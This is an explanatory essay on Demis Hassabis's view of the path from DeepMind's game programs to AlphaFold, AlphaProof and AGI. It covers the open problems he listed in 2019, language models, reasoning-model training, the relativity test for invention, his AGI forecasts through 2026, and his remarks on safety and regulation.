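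*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the knowledge built into the network. For example, if amino acid A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A cannot be more than 11 Å from C. The network updates its information about each pair of amino acids using the other two sides of the triangles that the pair belongs to, which helps it keep the distances consistent. AlphaFold is still very different from an expert system. For instance, it learned to place hydrogen bonds although nobody wrote a rule for scoring them.

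By contrast, the programs from AlphaGo to AlphaZero had become stronger as DeepMind removed human knowledge. AlQuraishi later found that AlphaFold 2 could beat the first version with 1 per cent of the training data. Jumper concludes that building the network around the problem was worth about 100 times as much data. This probably overstates the role of protein knowledge a little, because AlphaFold 2 also had more general improvements, such as training the whole system together instead of in two stages. But it makes sense that built-in knowledge helped more here, because AlphaFold had a limited set of measured proteins and had to learn as much as possible from each one, while AlphaZero could always play more games.

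One can still argue that AlphaFold came from the games work. Hassabis describes both as learning a model of a huge space and then using it to guide a search. The description fits the first AlphaFold, in which the network narrowed down the possible shapes and gradient descent looked for the best one. It fits AlphaFold 2 less well, because that network outputs the shape directly and refines it over several passes.

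AlphaFold 2 also learned partly from its own output. An early version predicted shapes for about 350,000 sequences, and the team trained the final version on a mixture of the more confident predictions and real structures. This is a bit like self-play, except that the program's own confidence was the only check on these shapes, whereas the rules of Go determine who won a game. Jumper and colleagues say that the network could reach high accuracy without this step, but that the step improved accuracy considerably.

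The clearest continuity between the games work and AlphaFold is in the people and their experience. David Silver is a co-author of both AlphaFold papers. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis said that AlphaFold 2 was worse than its predecessor for six months to a year after the redesign, and that having seen games projects through similar periods helped. AlphaFold's ambition also seems to have come from the games work, but rather little of its algorithm did.

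### What AlphaFold 2 achieved

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each structure, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, and the organisers had told DeepMind that predictions would need an error below 1 Å to compete with experiments. On a larger set of newly published proteins without close templates, the median was 1.46 Å. DeepMind (2020) announced that the organisers had recognised AlphaFold as a solution to the protein-folding problem. The organisers' own wording, as quoted by Durrani, was the narrower "largely solved for single proteins". Moult, who was unimpressed by hype in 2018, called this result "amazing".

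In 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures, including nearly every human protein. Hassabis said in 2022 that decades of experiments had covered about 17 per cent of human proteins, and that AlphaFold covered 36 per cent with very high accuracy. The database grew to more than 200 million structures that year, and over two million researchers had used it by late 2024. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. David Baker, whose laboratory had created Foldit, received the other half for designing new proteins.

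Most of the remaining limits come from the data. Accuracy drops sharply when the databases hold fewer than about 30 related sequences, and AlphaFold 2 was much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. AlphaFold 2 predicts one fixed shape, while some proteins switch between several and others have no stable shape on their own. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles other molecules such as DNA and RNA, but Jumper calls it "more hit and miss" there because it has fewer examples to learn from.

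Progress on proteins themselves has slowed. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on groups of proteins bound together, but that the advantage disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated many more candidate structures. *A Collagen Triple Helix without the Superhelical Twist* compared an AlphaFold 3 prediction with a measured bundle of collagen-like chains. The program predicted a tube of even width, while the real bundle is narrow at one end and wide at the other. But AlphaFold 3 gave its prediction a very low confidence score, and biologists can use these scores to decide when they still need an experiment.

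### AlphaProof, where AlphaZero's method carried over

Mathematics suits AlphaZero's method better than biology does, because a computer can check a proof without a known answer to compare it with. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, uses Lean much as AlphaZero uses the rules of chess. Its network suggests the next steps in a proof and estimates how promising each line of reasoning is, a tree search explores them, and Lean checks the result. Valid proofs provide the reward that trains the network. Proving theorems this way meets all three of Hassabis's criteria, with Lean as a perfect simulator.

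Mathematics has no opponent that improves along with the program, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems instead. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. To solve the hardest problems, AlphaProof also practised on variants of them. It first learned from proofs written by people, so in that respect it is closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaZero.

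At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. A second program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored as high as a silver medallist. The conditions were easier than the students', because people translated the problems into Lean first and the programs had days instead of hours. But the result is much better evidence than AlphaFold that AlphaZero's way of learning works outside games.

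Proof checkers have since become important well beyond contests. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof that month of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI, and ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude is a general-purpose language model, not a descendant of AlphaZero, so the proof is better evidence for the value of an automatic checker than for AlphaZero's particular method.

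## What the lecture said was missing on the road to AGI

Before moving from games to science in the lecture, Hassabis spent a chapter titled "Many key challenges remain" on what his systems could not yet do. According to Dominguez, the slides listed five challenges: unsupervised learning, memory, transfer learning, imagination-based planning and language understanding.

Dominguez is the only source for this exact list, but Hassabis had given a similar one three months earlier. In December 2018 he told VentureBeat that DeepMind was working towards "a kind of neuroscience roadmap" of the abilities a human-level system would need. He mentioned transfer learning, imagining future scenarios, planning, language, conceptual knowledge and symbolic reasoning. He also agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that future systems would learn mostly without labels. Memory is the only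 item on Dominguez's list that he didn't mention in that interview, and it was his own research field, so the list is probably right. He spoke again in Princeton in May 2019, but the notice from the Institute for Advanced Study (2019) mentions only "a lightning summary of where AI has been and where it's going".

Hassabis did not think AGI was close. "There's still much further to go," he told VentureBeat. He explained that board games are easy in one respect, because each move has a clear result, while the real world is "much more tricky to figure out". That December, he also wrote in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019) that "many grand challenges remain". He gave no date for AGI either time.

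### The five problems and where they stand

Unsupervised learning means learning from data that nobody has labelled. For example, a program can learn to predict the next word from millions of sentences. Today's language models are first trained this way, which is also how they came to understand language. Sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" are a standard test of understanding. Here "it" means the trophy, but it would mean the suitcase if the last word were "small". Programs often got such sentences wrong in 2019, but current models rarely do. Unsupervised learning and language understanding are now largely solved, at least for text.

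Transfer learning means using what was learned in one task to do another. In 2018 Hassabis gave the example of a person starting a new Atari game, who quickly sees what to run away from and what to go towards. A program has to learn to see before it can learn to play. VentureBeat reported that AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion in total. None of that training helped it with another game. A language model can pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. Hinton made this point on a panel with Hassabis in October 2023 (transcript posted by CBMM, 2023). He said that people used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a blank network, which was unfair to the network, and that an undergraduate and a large language model differ much less in how much data they need for a new task. Transfer to the physical world is further behind, and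 Hassabis said in January 2026 that robotics was still "way off".

Imagination-based planning means trying out actions in a mental model before taking one. Hassabis studied imagination for his doctorate partly because of its role in planning, and in his 2019 interview for DeepMind: The Podcast he described it as "simulating things in the future, in your mind". AlphaZero plans in this sense, but it uses rules that people gave it. DeepMind has since built programs that learn how a world behaves. One of them, Genie 3, which Hassabis showed in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk around in. Long-term planning is harder. In January 2026 Hassabis said that AI systems still could not plan the way people do when they spend four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years.

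Memory has changed least. A language model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but ordinary use does not change its weights. If a user mentions on Monday that a colleague has moved to Paris, the model can use that fact on Tuesday only if other software saves it and puts it back in the context window. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz called this a "goldfish brain" when he interviewed Hassabis at Davos that January. According to Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Hassabis replied that a way of changing the model itself over time "has not been cracked yet".

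Dominguez gives the slide too much credit in calling the five problems "the exact research agenda" that produced Claude and ChatGPT. Many researchers would have listed language understanding as an open problem in 2019, and listing it did not require knowing how to solve it.

### Human text or the system's own experience

DeepMind's board-game programs had improved as the team removed human examples, so the solution surprised anyone who took AlphaZero as the model for progress. It came from language models, which learned from more human examples than any earlier system.

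In its basic training, a language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Raising the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69. AlphaGo's first network learned to predict human moves in much the same way. A language model is still a self-learning system in Hassabis's sense, but its training resembles the part of AlphaGo that DeepMind later dropped.

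Hassabis acknowledged the surprise on the 2023 panel. He said that five years earlier, he and his colleagues would have discussed whether a system needed a body or a simulated world to form abstract concepts and connect them to reality. "It just turns out, there is this other way to do it," he said. He compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution, without which people would have had to jump straight to nuclear or solar power. He also guessed, plausibly, that some connection to reality "seeps through" when people rate a model's answers and the model trains on their ratings, because the people live in the real world.

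Text worked so well partly because a network can learn a lot from each example. Hinton complained to VentureBeat in 2018 that reinforcement learning relies on a "wimpy" signal, an occasional single number used to adjust millions of weights. Next-word prediction, by contrast, gives the network a correct answer at every word.

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that useful human data is running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that a system cannot discover much that is new by imitating people. They want agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. Rewards should come from measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results, instead of a person's opinion of whether an answer looks good. They point out that a system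 that imitated the thinking of 300 years ago might explain the physical world in Newton's terms, and would need to test its ideas against reality to get further.

Current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, support both sides. An early and well-documented case is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek took a language model that had already learned from text and set it mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. The model made several attempts at each problem. Training then compared each attempt's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

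A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

Suppose the model makes four attempts, and the correct one earns 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. Training makes the words of the correct attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics contest rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent without any worked solutions being shown to it at this stage.

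This is good evidence for Silver and Sutton's view that systems can improve a lot by learning from results. But if all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. DQN was stuck in the same way on Montezuma's Revenge. R1-Zero could get started because training on human text had already made it right some of the time. So far, learning from experience has worked best after training by imitation, and mostly where a program can check the answers.

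Hassabis takes a similar middle position. He told Kantrowitz that large models trained on broad data would certainly be a "key component" of AGI, and that he was only unsure whether they would be the sole one. He leaned towards thinking that AGI would need one or two more big breakthroughs. He named AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero as the best past work on continual learning, and hoped to combine their methods with large models. They are a little less relevant to continual learning than this suggests. AlphaZero trained on one game at a time, and DeepMind stopped its training before matches. An assistant would have to learn new things every day without losing what it already knew, and neural networks tend to overwrite old skills when they train on new ones.

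### Invention and the relativity test

Memory and planning are at least abilities that researchers know how to describe. Hassabis also thinks AGI needs a kind of creativity that is harder to pin down. In his 2022 lecture, Hassabis distinguished three levels:

- **Interpolation** is working within known examples. A system that has seen millions of cats and dogs forms a sort of average of each and uses it to judge new pictures.
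- **Extrapolation** is going beyond them. His example was move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where Go masters would never play so early. About 100 moves later, a fight spread across the board from the bottom left, and the stone was in the perfect place to decide it.
- **Invention** would be coming up with Go itself. He said no AI system could do this.

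Interpolation and extrapolation are hard to separate, since any new picture of a cat differs somewhat from the old ones. Invention is easier to distinguish from extrapolation. AlphaGo was given a goal and found a new way to reach it, while whoever invented Go had to decide what would make a good game.

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Hassabis proposed a test for invention. Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had just argued in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models would fail. He separates deduction (drawing conclusions from premises) and induction (finding a general rule in many observations) from abduction (proposing a new explanation). Zahavy argues that Einstein had too few observations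 for induction and that nobody can deduce the premises of a theory. A language model might do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but it lacks a way to make the "jump" to them. He suggests that models of the physical world could help.

Several people have tried versions of the test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, by the Chinese science journalist 张 (2026), summarises a *Nature* report on them. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments that had puzzled physicists. When given the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Most of its answers sounded like old physics but were failures. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s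 because some dates in the archives were wrong.

Leaks of this kind could let a system pass by remembering the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) shows how hard they are to exclude. The researchers used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test models trained on historical text. They measured how well each model predicted text about an event, and the predictions were worse for later events. But the researchers did not think this ruled out leaks, so they also asked the models about each event directly.

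The 1911 cut-off is a bigger problem. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to argue that gravity bends light. A system trained on everything up to 1911 could read both papers. It would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and time, which took Einstein four more years, but it wouldn't have to make the jump that interests Zahavy most. A 1906 cut-off would test invention better. Hla's model had the earlier cut-off, but he then gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which contains the same idea.

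A failure would not prove much either. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a system limited to it will be weaker at everything, including the physics the test requires. The test also covers only part of what Hassabis means by AGI. He told Kantrowitz that an AGI would need physical skills and the ability to found a new style of art, as Picasso did. Almost everyone would fail the relativity test, but Hassabis argues that the human brain has managed such things at least occasionally, so a system with all human abilities should be capable of them.

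An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan avoids the problem of leaks. 张 reports that in July 2026 Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. Instead of one law of gravity, the model produced a different, wrong law for each system. This is direct evidence of a system learning to predict without finding the underlying theory. It was a specialised model, though, so a stronger general one might do better.

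The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to classify. In January, before most of them, Hassabis said that AI systems were "nowhere near" true invention, no matter how many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems they solved. In May an AI disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture. Mullainathan called this genuine conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on existing ideas. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was a far greater achievement, but it too answered a question that a person had asked. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems also helped to produce a candidate framework for quantum gravity in the same ten days. That sounds closer to what Hassabis wants, but a computer cannot check a theory of nature the way it checks a proof. According to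 the article, people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

These results are very advanced extrapolation. They also make the boundary between extrapolation and invention less clear than it looked in 2022, because a hard proof can require new concepts even when the question is old. Nobody has yet shown a system that finds an important question by itself.

### A shorter forecast

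Hassabis's forecasts for AGI changed considerably during 2026. He gave the January forecast to Kantrowitz, and the Shanghai news site The Paper compares the later ones in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

| When he spoke | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by 2031 |
| June 2026 | three to five years | 2029–2031 |
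| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis said in October, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," as quoted by Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. His estimates follow a less tidy sequence than the table suggests. In an interview after he stepped down as chief executive, he put the odds of AGI by 2030 at roughly 50 per cent, according to The AI Corner. The estimates also depend on the definition of AGI, and his is stricter than most. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI has already said the AGI era has begun.

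His list of gaps does not fit easily with a forecast of two to three years. Planning and memory were on his slides in 2019, on his list of missing abilities at the 2023 panel, and on it again in January 2026. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* argues that all of his missing pieces are probably decades-old research problems. For example, papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system breaks a long task into smaller goals, go back to the early 1990s. The post adds that most of the new money goes into scaling up existing kinds of model, not into the new science Hassabis says is necessary. People who thought about when these particular problems would be solved would mostly expect AGI later.

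The age of a problem is a poor guide to when it will be solved. Researchers had worked on language understanding since the 1950s, and it was still on Hassabis's list in March 2019. Within about four years, they had largely solved it, mostly by scaling up an existing method. Memory and planning could follow the same pattern.

This reply shows that a short forecast is reasonable, but not that two or three years is more likely than ten. To show that, Hassabis would need to point to recent progress on the gaps. 澎湃新闻 traces his new confidence partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. The company raised 2.1 billion dollars in May and plans its first human trials. Its software is reportedly more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest combinations of proteins and drug-like molecules. That is a good sign for AI as a scientific tool, but it has little to do with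 whether a system can keep learning or plan years ahead.

### Safety

Neither the abstract nor the chapter titles of the 2019 lecture mention safety. Somebody may have asked about it afterwards, and a chapter list doesn't show what Hassabis believed. DeepMind was working on safety, since his December 2019 post mentions the company's blog on AI safety research.

He was more specific on the 2023 panel, where he said researchers needed to understand AI systems much better and called for perhaps 100 times as much work on analysing what happens inside them. He also wanted independent academics to develop rigorous tests, including tests of whether a system can deceive. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried at Stanford in June 2026 about a "race to the bottom" among the leading AI companies and asked for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep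 up.

By October he was stressing the risk of bad regulation. Kanchwala quotes him as saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and that governments should understand the technology better before they write rules. The same month, at a summit in Dublin, he reportedly warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards. Wanting good rules is consistent with fearing bad ones, but if AGI really is two or three years away, governments that wait until they understand it may not have rules in place before it arrives.
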